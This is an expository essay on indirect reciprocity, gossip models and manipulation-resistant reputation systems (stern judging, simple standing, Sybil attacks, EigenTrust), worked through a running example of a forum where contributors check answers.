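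The difference is much larger for "staying", another of the leading eight. Under this rule, observers leave a donor's standing unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. About 98% of opinions are good if everyone watches the same interactions, but Morsky and colleagues calculate that only 50% are good if each observer judges a separate interaction.

Separate observation also weakens the reason to refuse cheats. If opinions are independent, a donor's low opinion of someone doesn't predict what the observers think, and 91% of them will probably think well of that person. Helping therefore improves the donor's standing just as much whether the donor thinks well or badly of the recipient. Image scoring has the same weakness. In the running example, a discriminator under simple standing gains 91 minutes per round, and someone who helps everybody gains 99.

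A forum could reduce this problem by attaching the disputed answer to every downvote, so that later readers judge the same evidence. They might still disagree, but fewer disagreements would come from seeing different evidence.

### The leading eight without a shared record

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight strategies when people miss some interactions and misread others. Most were no longer stable, and even when one did evolve, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common. A press account, *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), reports that most of the strategies did not evolve at all.

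Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, later reran this kind of simulation as a baseline. Their 50 players saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what they saw, and the benefit of help was five times its cost. Players could follow one of the leading eight, help everyone or help nobody, and they mostly chose by copying others who were earning more. Only one of the eight, L2, became common, and the population used it 89% of the time.

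Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reached a more hopeful conclusion by a different method. They calculated the full distribution of opinions in a very large population and tested each of the 16 rules that consider only the action and the recipient's standing against the other 15. Only simple standing, shunning and the rule of calling everyone bad can be stable, and the last two produce little cooperation. Stern judging is never stable. When one mark in ten was wrong, simple standing was stable against all the other rules at a *b*/*c* of 3. It lost to image scoring when the ratio was 1.1 or less, and to the rule of calling everyone good when it was 20 or more. The stable range widens as mistakes become rarer.

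They extended the analysis to the rest of the leading eight, testing each against people who always help and people who never do. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, trace the outcome largely to two of the three marks that the leading eight leave open, both of which concern helping someone bad:

| Rules | Mark for a good donor who helps someone bad | Mark for a bad donor who helps someone bad | Cooperation when errors are rare | Stability |
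|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (simple standing), L4, L7 (staying) | Good | Either | Nearly complete | Keep out defectors, but lose to unconditional helpers once *b*/*c* exceeds about 2 |
| L2, L5 | Bad | Good | About 80% | Stable over a wider range |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Half or less | Always loses to defectors |
| L8 | Bad | Bad | Half or less | Loses to defectors unless *b*/*c* exceeds about 5 to 10 |

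Approving of a good donor who helps someone bad stops disagreements from spreading, as it did for D. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies this mark as the main factor in how quickly each of the eight recovers from a single disagreement. But this approval also makes discriminators vulnerable to people who help everybody. If everyone watches the same interactions, 1% of marks are wrong and *b*/*c* is 6, a discriminator gains 98.0 minutes per round and an unconditional helper gains 98.8, because the helper never makes a refusal that looks unjustified. The advantage is small, but if unconditional helpers spread far enough, nobody is left to refuse cheats.

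This limit of 2 seems to contradict the earlier result that simple standing can be stable at much higher ratios, but the two analyses used slightly different rivals. In the earlier one, the most generous rival tries to think well of everyone but sometimes misjudges a person and refuses to help. Those refusals look unjustified to nearly everyone, which is enough to give discriminators the higher payoff again. In the later one, the rivals are unconditional helpers, who ignore reputations and, in the calculation that gives the limit of 2, never refuse anyone. Because the result depends on such a small detail, it is a weak basis for choosing a platform's rules.

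Cooperation can also survive the presence of unconditional helpers. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) simulated private opinions and found that discriminators and unconditional helpers could coexist stably, although cooperation was generally more fragile than with a shared record.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their disagreement with Hilbe and colleagues to the test each group used. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculate whether an established rule can keep out a rare new strategy when chance plays no part. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, a strategy can spread through the whole population by chance, and the rule it replaced then has to become established again. Simple standing can pass the stability test and still do badly in the simulations, because it rarely recovers once defectors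 have taken over. The simulations are probably the better guide for a community that is new or already full of unchecked work, and the stability results for one whose members usually check work honestly.

### Careless and careful judges

To compare careless judges with careful ones, Le and Baek gave each of 100 people a rate of assessment error between zero and 50%. Under simple standing, their approximation predicts that someone who never errs will think well of about 75% of others, while someone who judges at random will think well of 50%. Careless judges therefore refuse more people, but their own reputations hardly suffer, so simple standing gives them little reason to take more care.

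L8 penalises carelessness most, but only because cooperation under it has mostly collapsed. Careful observers come to think badly of nearly everyone and so rarely help. Careless observers wrongly think better of people, so they help more but get no more help in return. A community that uses simple standing would do better to check its reviewers separately, for example by having them rate some answers whose quality it already knows.

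### Graded scores

One remedy for disagreement is to let opinions change gradually. Schmid and colleagues replaced the two labels with private scores from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each action they approve of, removes one for each action they disapprove of, and counts anyone at zero or above as good. A single misreading then seldom changes how an observer treats someone. When observers misread 10% of actions, cooperation stayed above 80% under L1, L2 and L7.

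Simple standing, stern judging, L4 and L5 still lost to defectors. Schmid and colleagues call these four rules "gullible" because observers approve when one person in bad standing refuses to help another. A group of defectors can then earn good standing by refusing to help one another. Preventing this adds a requirement to the original conditions for the leading eight. The result also counts against simple standing, which had survived the stability analysis.

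Finer scores slow the correction of mistakes, and in the simulations an intermediate number of grades worked best. Moving from two grades to three cut the use of L2 from 89% to 46%. Similarly, in the model with continuous opinions, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost when opinions respond only weakly to what people do.

A cheat could also exploit the cushion. A contributor with a score of 5 can skip five checks, saving 100 minutes, and still count as good. Someone who checks every second answer would move between 4 and 5 indefinitely, saving 20 minutes with each skipped check, while under a two-label system they would lose their good standing with every unchecked answer. The simulations didn't include this strategy, because the only rivals always helped or never helped. A platform that uses points would need another defence against it, such as giving more weight to recent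 marks.

### Generosity and the donor's point of view

Observers could also forgive some bad verdicts by turning them into good ones. Under simple standing with separate observations and 1% errors, forgiving one bad verdict in ten raises the share of good opinions from 91% to 95%, because fewer honest people have a bad reputation that can spread to others. But someone who never helps is then in good standing 16% of the time instead of 10%. Forgiving one in five raises the figures to 97% and 23%. Even then, cheating is the worse choice in the running example, because a cheat gains only 28 minutes per question asked, while a discriminator gains 97 for each question asked and answered. If a check saved the reader only slightly more time than it took, the same rate of forgiveness could make cheating worthwhile.

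In theory, the most effective remedy is for observers to judge a refusal by what the donor believed about the recipient. A discriminator always acts correctly by that standard, so if observers always use it, 99% of opinions are good under both simple standing and stern judging. If they use it half the time, the share of good opinions rises from 50% to 91% under stern judging and from 91% to 98% under simple standing.

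However, the observer has to find out what the donor believed, and a cheat can lie about it. Suppose a contributor refuses every request and says each time that the person asking looked like a spammer. If observers always accept the excuse, the contributor is in good standing 99% of the time and gains 119 minutes per question, compared with 99 for an honest discriminator. A language model could write a different, plausible excuse for each refusal. Counting only opinions the donor recorded before the request arrived would be safer, though a determined cheat could record bad opinions of everyone in advance.

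### When mistakes are shared or deliberate

These results all assume that observers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when many of them are copies of one AI model. If all the observers are copies of the same model and read the same evidence in the same way, they never disagree. The shared-record equations then apply, and the share of good opinions under stern judging rises from 50% to 99%.

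But the mistakes may now fall on the same people every time. With independent random errors, a contributor who gets a wrong mark will usually get a correct one next time. If a model consistently misjudges answers in awkward English, the people who write them can't recover by doing good work. If they are only 1% of contributors, the overall error rate would still look low, even though they would gain nothing by checking their answers.

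Two models can produce less agreement than one. Suppose half the contributors are copies of one model and half of another, everyone watches every interaction, and each model misjudges 1% of actions independently of the other. Copies of the same model always agree about the recipient, so they approve of one another's decisions. According to the equations, under stern judging each model ends up rating 99% of its own copies as good but only 50% of the other model's, although neither is biased towards its own copies. Under simple standing, the figures are 99% and 97%. Real models' errors would partly overlap, which would slow the split but might not prevent it. Mixing models can be a sensible way for a platform to catch more errors, but it is much safer under a rule that lets observers disagree about a recipient and still agree about the donor.

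The results apply least well to deliberate errors, because a dishonest observer can choose whom to misjudge and when. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. Players tended to ignore information from others when it became unreliable, but strangers on a large forum have little other information about each other.

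## Models of gossip, honest and dishonest

Members of a large forum can see only a small part of what the others do, so they base most of their opinions of one another on what somebody else wrote or said. Copying one another's opinions reduces the disagreement that ruins rules such as stern judging, but people can copy a lie as easily as the truth.

Many models of indirect reciprocity assume that gossip travels fast enough to give everyone the same opinion of each person. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) works out how much gossip this takes.

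### How gossip produces agreement

Their model repeats a cycle until the share of good opinions settles:

1. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else, once as donor and once as recipient.
2. Each observer privately judges each donor on one randomly chosen interaction, with a small chance of a mistake.
3. People gossip in one of two ways. In gossip with peers, everyone picks a random peer in each round and adopts that peer's opinion of the person under discussion. In gossip with a single source, one random member serves as the source, and each person adopts the source's opinion with probability *Q* or otherwise keeps their own.
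4. Observers judge donors again, using the opinions that they now hold.

Suppose A thinks a contributor is honest and B thinks the contributor is a cheat. In a community of *N* people, A and B have a 1/*N* chance of copying the same peer in the next round, after which they agree. Each round therefore removes 1/*N* of the disagreement on average. After *T* rounds, a fraction exp(−*τ*) of the disagreement remains, where *τ* = *T*/*N*. With a single source, A and B are certain to agree only if both consult it, which happens with probability *Q*².

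If everyone is a discriminator and *r* is the share of good opinions, two people's opinions of a third compare as follows:

| | Before gossip | After gossip with peers | After gossip with a single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the person is good | *r*² | *r*² + *r*(1 − *r*)(1 − exp(−*τ*)) | *r*² + *r*(1 − *r*)*Q*² |
| Both think the person is bad | (1 − *r*)² | (1 − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)(1 − exp(−*τ*)) | (1 − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)*Q*² |
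| They disagree | 2*r*(1 − *r*) | 2*r*(1 − *r*)exp(−*τ*) | 2*r*(1 − *r*)(1 − *Q*²) |

The last two columns are identical when *τ* = −ln(1 − *Q*²), so the two forms of gossip are mathematically equivalent. In practice, though, peer gossip needs more rounds as the community grows. Consulting the source 80% of the time has the same effect as about 100 rounds of peer gossip among 100 people, or 10,000 rounds among 10,000. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that no finite amount of peer gossip would change the level of agreement in an infinite population. A large forum can therefore hardly rely on word of mouth to produce a consensus, but it can publish a score for its members to consult.

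### How much gossip is enough

In the running example, a check takes 20 minutes and saves the reader 120, and observers get one mark in a hundred wrong. Under stern judging, someone who never checks is in good standing with probability 0.99 − 0.98*r*, and gains 120 minutes times that probability for each question asked. A discriminator gains 100*r* for each question asked and answered. The discriminator does better when *r* is above 0.546, but without gossip *r* is only 0.5. The equations give these results:

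| Chance of adopting the source's opinion (*Q*) | Equivalent rounds of peer gossip among 100 people | Share of good opinions | Discriminator's gain (minutes) | Cheat's gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 30% | 9 | 55% | 55 | 54 |
| 50% | 29 | 66% | 66 | 41 |
| 80% | 102 | 97% | 97 | 5 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 99% | 99 | 2 |

Honest checking becomes the better choice at a *Q* of about 29%. For the general case, write *x* for *b*/*c*, and let *μ* and *μ*ₑ again be the rates of assessment and execution errors. Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that discriminators are stable under stern judging if and only if *x* exceeds

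*x*₀ = 1 / [(1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *μ*ₑ)],

which is also the requirement with a shared record, and *τ* exceeds

*τ*\* = ln{[2 − *x*/(*x* − 1/(2(1 − *μ*)))] × *x*/(*x* − *x*₀)}.

In the main example, *b*/*c* is 5 and both error rates are 2%. The minimum *τ* is then 0.118, which means 12 rounds of gossip among 100 people or a *Q* of 33%.

The amount of gossip needed depends heavily on the benefit. If the check in the running example saves the reader 30 minutes instead of 120, the minimum *Q* rises from 29% to 59%. Errors matter less when the benefit is large. With a benefit of 120 minutes, raising the error rate from 1% to 10% increases the minimum only to 34%.

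In this example, simple standing keeps cheats out without gossip, because 91% of opinions are good even when everyone judges alone. Gossip raises that share to 97% at a *Q* of 50%. Gossip hardly helps under shunning, where only 3% of opinions are good even at a *Q* of 80%.

Without gossip, however, people who help everyone gain more than discriminators under simple standing. Murase and Hilbe (2024) prove in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that some version of this problem affects every such rule when opinions are independent. Either always helping or never helping is then a best response. In the running example, discriminators under simple standing gain more than unconditional helpers only when *Q* is above 91%. At lower levels, the two types can coexist in a stable mixture that still shuts out cheats, according to Kawakatsu and colleagues.

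Universal defection stays stable however much people gossip. In simulations with stern judging and a *τ* of 0.4, cooperation took over only when enough of the 100 people were discriminators at the start.

### Who talks to whom

In this model anyone can gossip with anyone, but real gossip mostly stays within social circles. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divides the population into equal gossip groups, each with its own shared opinions. As the number of groups grows, cooperation can collapse under stern judging and shunning, but it remains stable under simple standing with any number of groups. In the running example, cooperation under stern judging would remain stable with up to ten groups, and it can remain stable with more if people interact mainly within their own group.

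*Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (Majewski and Giardini, 2024) simulated 16 to 36 agents gossiping along real networks of friendship and dislike from organisations. Agents chose whether to pass on each story according to their feelings about the listener and the target. The population became richer overall than when information reached everyone, but cooperators suffered because they couldn't tell which partners were defectors. The paper cites a finding that only 1% of possible combinations of speaker, listener and target occur in real workplace gossip. If forum gossip is similarly selective, most readers will never hear the warning they need.

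In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) found that the reach of gossip also affects how much AI agents cooperate when they learn by trial and error. They varied how far agents could send their opinions, from nowhere to the whole population. In a game where agents pick apples from a shared field, gossip made them less likely to strip the field bare. However, the experiment rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation, and none of them could lie.

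### Garbled and biased gossip

Gossip changes as people retell it. Suppose 1% of retellings turn a good opinion into a bad one and another 1% do the reverse. After nine rounds, 83% of the original difference in reputation between an honest person and a cheat remains, but after 100 rounds, only 13% does. People may agree more as they gossip, even as their opinions become less related to anyone's conduct. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that with such unbiased noise, stern judging needs more gossip and a larger benefit, even if gossip continues indefinitely.

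Biased gossip can help or harm cooperation. If people more often turn bad reports into good ones than the reverse, less gossip is needed to make cooperation stable. With enough of this bias, noisy gossip can work better than perfectly accurate gossip, because people converge on good opinions of one another. A bias towards bad reports usually does harm, but under stern judging a very strong negative bias can help when gossip is noisy, because people then agree about who is bad and refusals to cooperate with them look justified again. Under simple standing and shunning, negative bias only makes it harder to keep defectors out.

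In this analysis, everyone has the same bias and applies it to everyone alike. Nearly all the people who benefit from false praise are honest, because the test is whether a few cheats can invade an honest population. The result therefore doesn't imply that a forum should welcome false praise. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, found nearly the opposite when they let groups choose some of their members. In groups of four, cooperation survived until listeners misheard almost half of all good reports as bad. Mishearing bad reports as good did more damage, because defectors could then get into several groups at once. A software project choosing maintainers resembles this second model, so its members should worry more about false praise than false blame.

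### When a gossiper gains by lying

Liars, unlike noise and uniform bias, respond to incentives, so lying can spread if it benefits people more than honesty does. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) cites the simulations in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* as evidence that this spread can threaten cooperation even when dishonest gossip is rare at first. A low rate of lying on a platform is therefore little reassurance if liars are doing better than honest users.

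Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, studied whether rumours could expose defectors who also lie. They counted both starting and passing on a story about someone's cooperativeness as spreading a rumour. Fonseca and Peters (2017) cite this work for the finding that discriminators do worse as gossip becomes less accurate. Nakamaru and Seki (2016) compared types of false information and ways for listeners to assess it. Kawakatsu and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people who always pass on false reports can sometimes do better than honest gossipers, although their lies tend to undermine cooperation.

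Wu and colleagues ask when a gossiper has a reason to be honest. Their answer depends on the gossiper's stake in two other people, which is how much the gossiper gains or loses when each does well. Let *l* be the stake in the listener, who is about to decide whether to help, and *t* the stake in the target of the gossip. A negative stake means the gossiper benefits from the other person's losses.

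If the target is honest, a truthful report leads the listener to help, which costs the listener *c* and gives the target *b*. Telling the truth pays the gossiper when

*tb* > *lc*.

If the target is a cheat, a truthful report saves the listener *c* and denies the target *b*, so telling the truth pays when

*lc* > *tb*.

These conditions are exact opposites, so no combination of stakes gives a gossiper an incentive to tell the truth about both honest people and cheats. For example, with *b* at 120 minutes and *c* at 20, a gossiper who cares equally about both people will vouch for the target whether or not the target checks answers. A gossiper who cares about the listener and wants the target to fail will condemn the target either way. A listener can therefore learn the gossiper's loyalties from these reports, but nothing about the target's conduct.

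This result is so bleak partly because the game happens once and the listener has no reputation to protect. Suppose instead that other observers know the target's true standing and apply stern judging to the listener. Being misled now harms the listener. Refusing an honest person saves 20 minutes but loses good standing worth about 118 minutes, and helping a cheat loses both the time and the standing. A gossiper who wants the listener to do well then gains by telling the truth about everyone, provided that the gossiper's stake in the target, friendly or hostile, is less than about four-fifths of the stake in the listener. Reviewers who have to work with the people they advise are in roughly this position, but the owner of an automated account that posts reviews of a rival's software is not, because the owner has no stake in the readers.

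Honesty is also easier when everyone wants the same outcome. In a stag hunt, the listener and a cooperative target both gain by working together, so anyone who cares about their combined welfare has a reason to be truthful. Two programmers deciding whether to write a library together face a situation more like a stag hunt than the donation game.

### Lies that fit what the listener believes

Wu and colleagues assume that listeners believe whatever they hear. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) gave listeners some ability to detect lies and liars some ability to avoid detection. Their simulated agents talk in pairs, only about how honest somebody is. Each agent keeps an estimate of everyone's honesty, including its own, and tries to make the others think it is honest.

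Listeners judge a statement partly by the speaker's reputation and partly by how well it fits what they already believe, so a liar keeps track of what each listener believes and repeats a slightly altered version of it. Most liars have a 10% chance of "blushing", which reveals the lie. Agents lie to promote those who speak well of them and to discredit those who don't.

In the simulations, groups developed echo chambers, self-deception and frozen opinions, and some liars ended up supporting one another's lies. Enßlin and colleagues call the game a proof of concept and warn that some effects may come from arbitrary modelling choices. Each agent's honesty is also constant, so the game can't show whether lying would spread. It does show a weakness in the common defence of distrusting claims that contradict one's own opinions. Someone who knows those opinions can easily deceive a person who relies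 on this defence, and a language model can read years of a maintainer's public comments before writing a complaint to suit them. Text posted under a username also has few involuntary signs of lying comparable to a blush.

Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, describe deception in nature as an arms race. Deceptive signals favour receivers who are better at spotting them, which favours more effective deception. With AI, a deceiver can try a new approach within minutes, but human readers take much longer to learn to recognise it.

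### One public source and the danger of capture

A platform could avoid much of this by broadcasting its own verdict on each contributor. Kawakatsu and colleagues list such public monitoring among the remedies others have proposed for private disagreement. It corresponds to a single source that everybody can consult in their model, except that their source is a different random member each period and a public institution is permanent.

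When people rely more on the institution, they agree more, but a cheat also gains more by corrupting it. Under stern judging with a *Q* of 30%, an endorsement from the institution raises a cheat's gain from 54 to 74 minutes per question. At 100%, it raises the gain from 2 minutes to 120, more than the 99 an honest contributor gets. A corrupted institution could also ruin a cheat's honest rival by calling the rival a cheat, and nobody would hold a different opinion to correct it.

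Choosing a new source at random each time limits the damage, because someone with one of 100 accounts would be the source only 1% of the time. But a person who secretly runs 30 of those accounts would be the source 30% of the time.

Another option is to have several institutions. Suppose three institutions judge everyone independently, and people pick one at random whenever they need an opinion. Under stern judging, the share of good opinions falls from 99% to 74%, because people who consult different institutions often disagree. Under simple standing, it falls only to 97%. A cheat who corrupts one of the three then gains 43 minutes per question, compared with 97 for an honest contributor, so cheating is no longer the better strategy. Stern judging therefore needs a dominant source or a great deal of gossip, while simple standing allows competing sources, which are harder to capture together.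 The institutions' judgments do have to be independent, because the same trick could fool all three if they use the same AI model.

### Cross-checking

Listeners can also protect themselves by asking more than one person. If each informant independently gives a false report one time in five, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of nine about 2%. When false reports are more common than true ones, asking more people makes the majority wrong more often. If 60% of reports are false, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%. Someone who can generate enough false reports can therefore benefit from listeners' cross-checking.

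Gossip itself also weakens cross-checking, which works only if informants formed their opinions separately. If people adopt a single source's opinion 80% of the time, any two informants have a 64% chance of both repeating that source. A listener who hears the same story from both may feel much surer without having learned anything new.

In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) tested cross-checking with 234 students in Budapest. In each round, the students played a prisoner's dilemma with two others and could send a happy, neutral or sad face about a third person. They also gave one another trust scores, and earned more if their average score was higher than those of five rivals. This gave them a reason to disparage their rivals, and messages about rivals were more negative.

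In one condition, students could ask for a second opinion about the same person. Cooperation there averaged 30.9%, compared with 41.8% in the control condition. The option stopped students from disparaging their rivals when the scores were worth little money, but not when they were worth ten times as much. Students with this option also became more guarded in their praise and often received contradictory messages.

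The comparison is a little unfair to cross-checking, because in the control condition the second message was about somebody new. Those students had less reliable information about each person but could hear about more people, a trade-off that a busy reader also faces. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the experiment had only four sessions per condition. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that second opinions will improve cooperation by themselves.

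### Rating the gossipers

The students also disregarded negative messages from people with bad reputations, and a negative message harmed its target more when the sender had a good reputation. This is a sensible defence as long as people with good reputations report honestly. If they don't, a cheat can first discredit the person most likely to expose them, and listeners will ignore that person's warning. A skilled programmer may also be a spiteful reviewer, so a platform that rates gossipers needs a separate score for the honesty of their reports.

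Excluding badly rated speakers can backfire. When Giardini and Vilone allowed gossip only between agents with no bad opinion of each other, cooperation fell faster as groups had less freedom to choose their members. Defectors in that model had useful information about other defectors, but they never lied on purpose. A platform with many deliberate liars might still do better to exclude them.

A separate score for reporting leads to a regress. A reader deciding whether to believe A's claim that B is a cheat can look at A's record as a reporter, but that record consists of other people's ratings of A's reports, and those people may be lying too. Rating them requires more raters, who also need ratings. A platform could stop at one level by rewarding raters who agree with the majority, but this punishes an honest rater whenever most of the others are mistaken or colluding.

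The regress ends when somebody compares a report with the work itself, for example by running the code. A platform can't do this for every report, but it can check some at random. If a false report is worth *g* to the liar, losing the right to rate costs *w*, and the platform checks a share *a* of reports, then lying doesn't pay when

*aw* > *g*.

For example, if a false report is worth 60 minutes and the right to rate is worth 600, the platform has to check more than one report in ten. At 20 minutes per check, that is just over two minutes for each report received. The checkers must be competent and honest, but there can be far fewer of them than raters, and anyone can repeat a check if the checkers publish their method. Whitewashing weakens this deterrent too, because it makes *w* small. Schemes that pay raters for honest reports are meant to avoid the time spent on checking.

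## Models of rating systems facing fake identities and false feedback

Evolutionary models treat cheats as people who happen to follow a different rule, whereas economists and computer scientists more often assume an attacker who knows the rules and looks for the most profitable way around them. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) consider three threats: whitewashing, dishonest or careless feedback, and "phantom" feedback from false identities.

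### Cheap new accounts

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large community whose members meet random partners in each period. Partners who both cooperate gain 1 each, and partners who both defect gain nothing. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a share *α* of the members. Everyone can see the full history of every account, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new account.

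If people had to keep their accounts, the community could punish anyone who cheated in the previous period. When new accounts are free, a cheat can gain 2 instead of 1, open a new account and be welcomed as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single defection, but then one vandal or one mistake would end cooperation for everybody.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Newcomers always cooperate with established members, who defect against them with probability *q*. An established member then expects 1 + *αq* in the next period, because a share *α* of partners are newcomers to exploit. A newcomer expects 1 − 2*q*(1 − *α*). The difference is *q*(2 − *α*), and a cheat is still around to suffer it with probability 1 − *α*. Cheating gains 1, so it doesn't pay as long as

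*q*(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*) ≥ 1.

If 10% of members leave each period, established members have to exploit newcomers 58% of the time, which wastes about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. With 25% turnover, the figures are 76% and 14%. The wasted share is *α*/(2 − *α*), where *α* is the fraction of members who leave each period. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large community whose members make occasional mistakes, so some distrust of honest newcomers is unavoidable as long as accounts are free.

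The same reasoning gives a waiting period for the forum in the running example, where a check takes 20 minutes and saves the reader 120. Suppose a new account takes five minutes to open and gets no help with its first *n* questions, though its owner has to post checked answers as usual. Waiting costs the owner 120*n* minutes of help. If a cheat can skip *k* checks before observers mark the old account bad, whitewashing doesn't pay when

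120*n* + 5 > 20*k*.

A wait of one question is more than enough if observers catch the first unchecked answer, but the wait has to be five questions if they take 30 answers to notice. Each honest newcomer then misses ten hours' worth of help, and someone who only ever has three questions gets no answers.

This calculation assumes that the cheat uses one account at a time. Someone preparing 50 spare accounts can keep getting help through an established one, so only the work of preparing each spare deters them. That work must take longer than the 600 minutes the account can later save, which raises the requirement from five checked answers to 30. If nobody checks newcomers' answers and a language model can fake one in a minute, the requirement rises to nearly 600 answers.

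An entry fee could replace the waiting period, but a fee hurts some people more than others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, losing money matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy members as to poor ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. Losing the same amount of money would similarly hurt a student with one account more than a company running thousands of automated accounts. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which requires identity checks that make new accounts scarce.

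### Measures that treat all accounts alike

Friedman and Resnick assume the public history is true. But most reputation measures depend on who has approved of whom, so someone with enough accounts can write much of that history. A measure is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of approval, so that swapping the accounts' names would not change the scores. A plain total of upvotes is symmetric, and so is the basic version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them.

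Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric measure can withstand false identities, except trivial ones, such as one that gives everybody the same score. Suppose X ranks below U on a forum with 1,000 accounts. X opens 1,000 more and has them rate one another exactly as the real accounts do. The forum now has two identical halves, so a symmetric measure must give U and the copy of U the same score. X owns the copy, so X now has an account that scores as high as U without winning any real person's approval. According to Loiseau's lecture notes, *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account, though the attack must then be tailored to the particular network.

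A measure can avoid this result by starting from an account that somebody has chosen to trust. No trust flows from that account into X's copied forum, so every account there scores zero. Maximum flow, one such measure, treats ratings as pipes of limited width. If a reader trusts A with 3 units and A trusts X with 2, no account behind X can receive more than 2 units, however many accounts X creates. Under this measure, X can still overtake a rival by splitting into two accounts so that trust no longer passes through X to the rival. Ranking people by their shortest path from the starting point prevents this as well, because anyone whose shortest path runs through X already ranks below X.

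These guarantees cover each account separately. Under maximum flow, X could create 100 accounts with 2 units of trust each and use each one to ask for help. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares everything an attacker's accounts receive with the honest work the attacker has done. Maximum flow fails this test because what the accounts receive can grow without limit while the work stays the same.

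The recommendation system in Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer's *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network* has a similar weakness, although it wasn't designed to resist false identities. Readers pick a recommendation at random, with more weight on sources they trust more. At one setting of the model, a source trusted at 0.9 has a weight of 3 and a source trusted at 0.1 has a weight of one third, so ten fake sources trusted at 0.1 together outweigh an honest source trusted at 0.9.

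Personal starting points also disadvantage honest people. Walter and colleagues multiply trust along each path and start every link at 0.5, so a contributor four links away begins at about 0.06 however good their work is. Someone with no chain of links to the starting point can't earn a score. Readers who start from different accounts will also disagree about the same contributor. Stern judging fails under such disagreement, though simple standing can still work.

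### EigenTrust with a colluding pair

A platform can avoid that disagreement by choosing one set of trusted accounts for everybody. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed such a measure for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off tampered files as real ones. Each account *i* counts its satisfactory dealings with *j*, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones and replaces negative results with zero. Dividing by the total over all accounts gives *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The global scores **t** then satisfy

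**t** = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ**t** + *a***p**.

*C* is the table of the *c*ᵢⱼ, **p** is one unit of trust divided among the pre-trusted accounts, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. An account's score comes partly from the ratings it receives, weighted by the raters' own scores, and partly from being on the pre-trusted list.

In an example with five accounts, P is pre-trusted, A and B are honest, and X and Y have agreed to praise only each other. X has impressed B once.

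| Rater | Trust in P | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in X | Trust in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.1 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

If *a* is zero, trust leaks from B to X and never comes back, so the pair eventually holds all of it. Solving the equation for larger values of *a* gives these shares:

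| *a* | P | A | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 19% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 24% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 19% | 20% | 2% |

A larger *a* weakens the pair, but it also makes the scores depend more on the list and less on what anyone has done. At 0.2, X and Y still gain from praising each other. If they rated nobody, the algorithm would send their trust back to P, and they would have 2% instead of 10%.

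The pair's total is (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust that flows in from B. Adding 100 more fakes to the ring wouldn't increase it, so X has to fool more honest people to gain more. The pair would gain far more if one of them got onto the pre-trusted list. If the platform mistakenly pre-trusts Y alongside P, the pair's share at *a* = 0.2 rises from 10% to 55%. Kamvar and colleagues therefore recommend pre-trusting very few people, such as the network's designers.

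In simulations, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when 70% of accounts belonged to a malicious group. Cheats also have little reason to whitewash, which means replacing an account that has a bad record with a new one, because EigenTrust gives both accounts a score of zero. But it assumes that people who share good files also rate others honestly.

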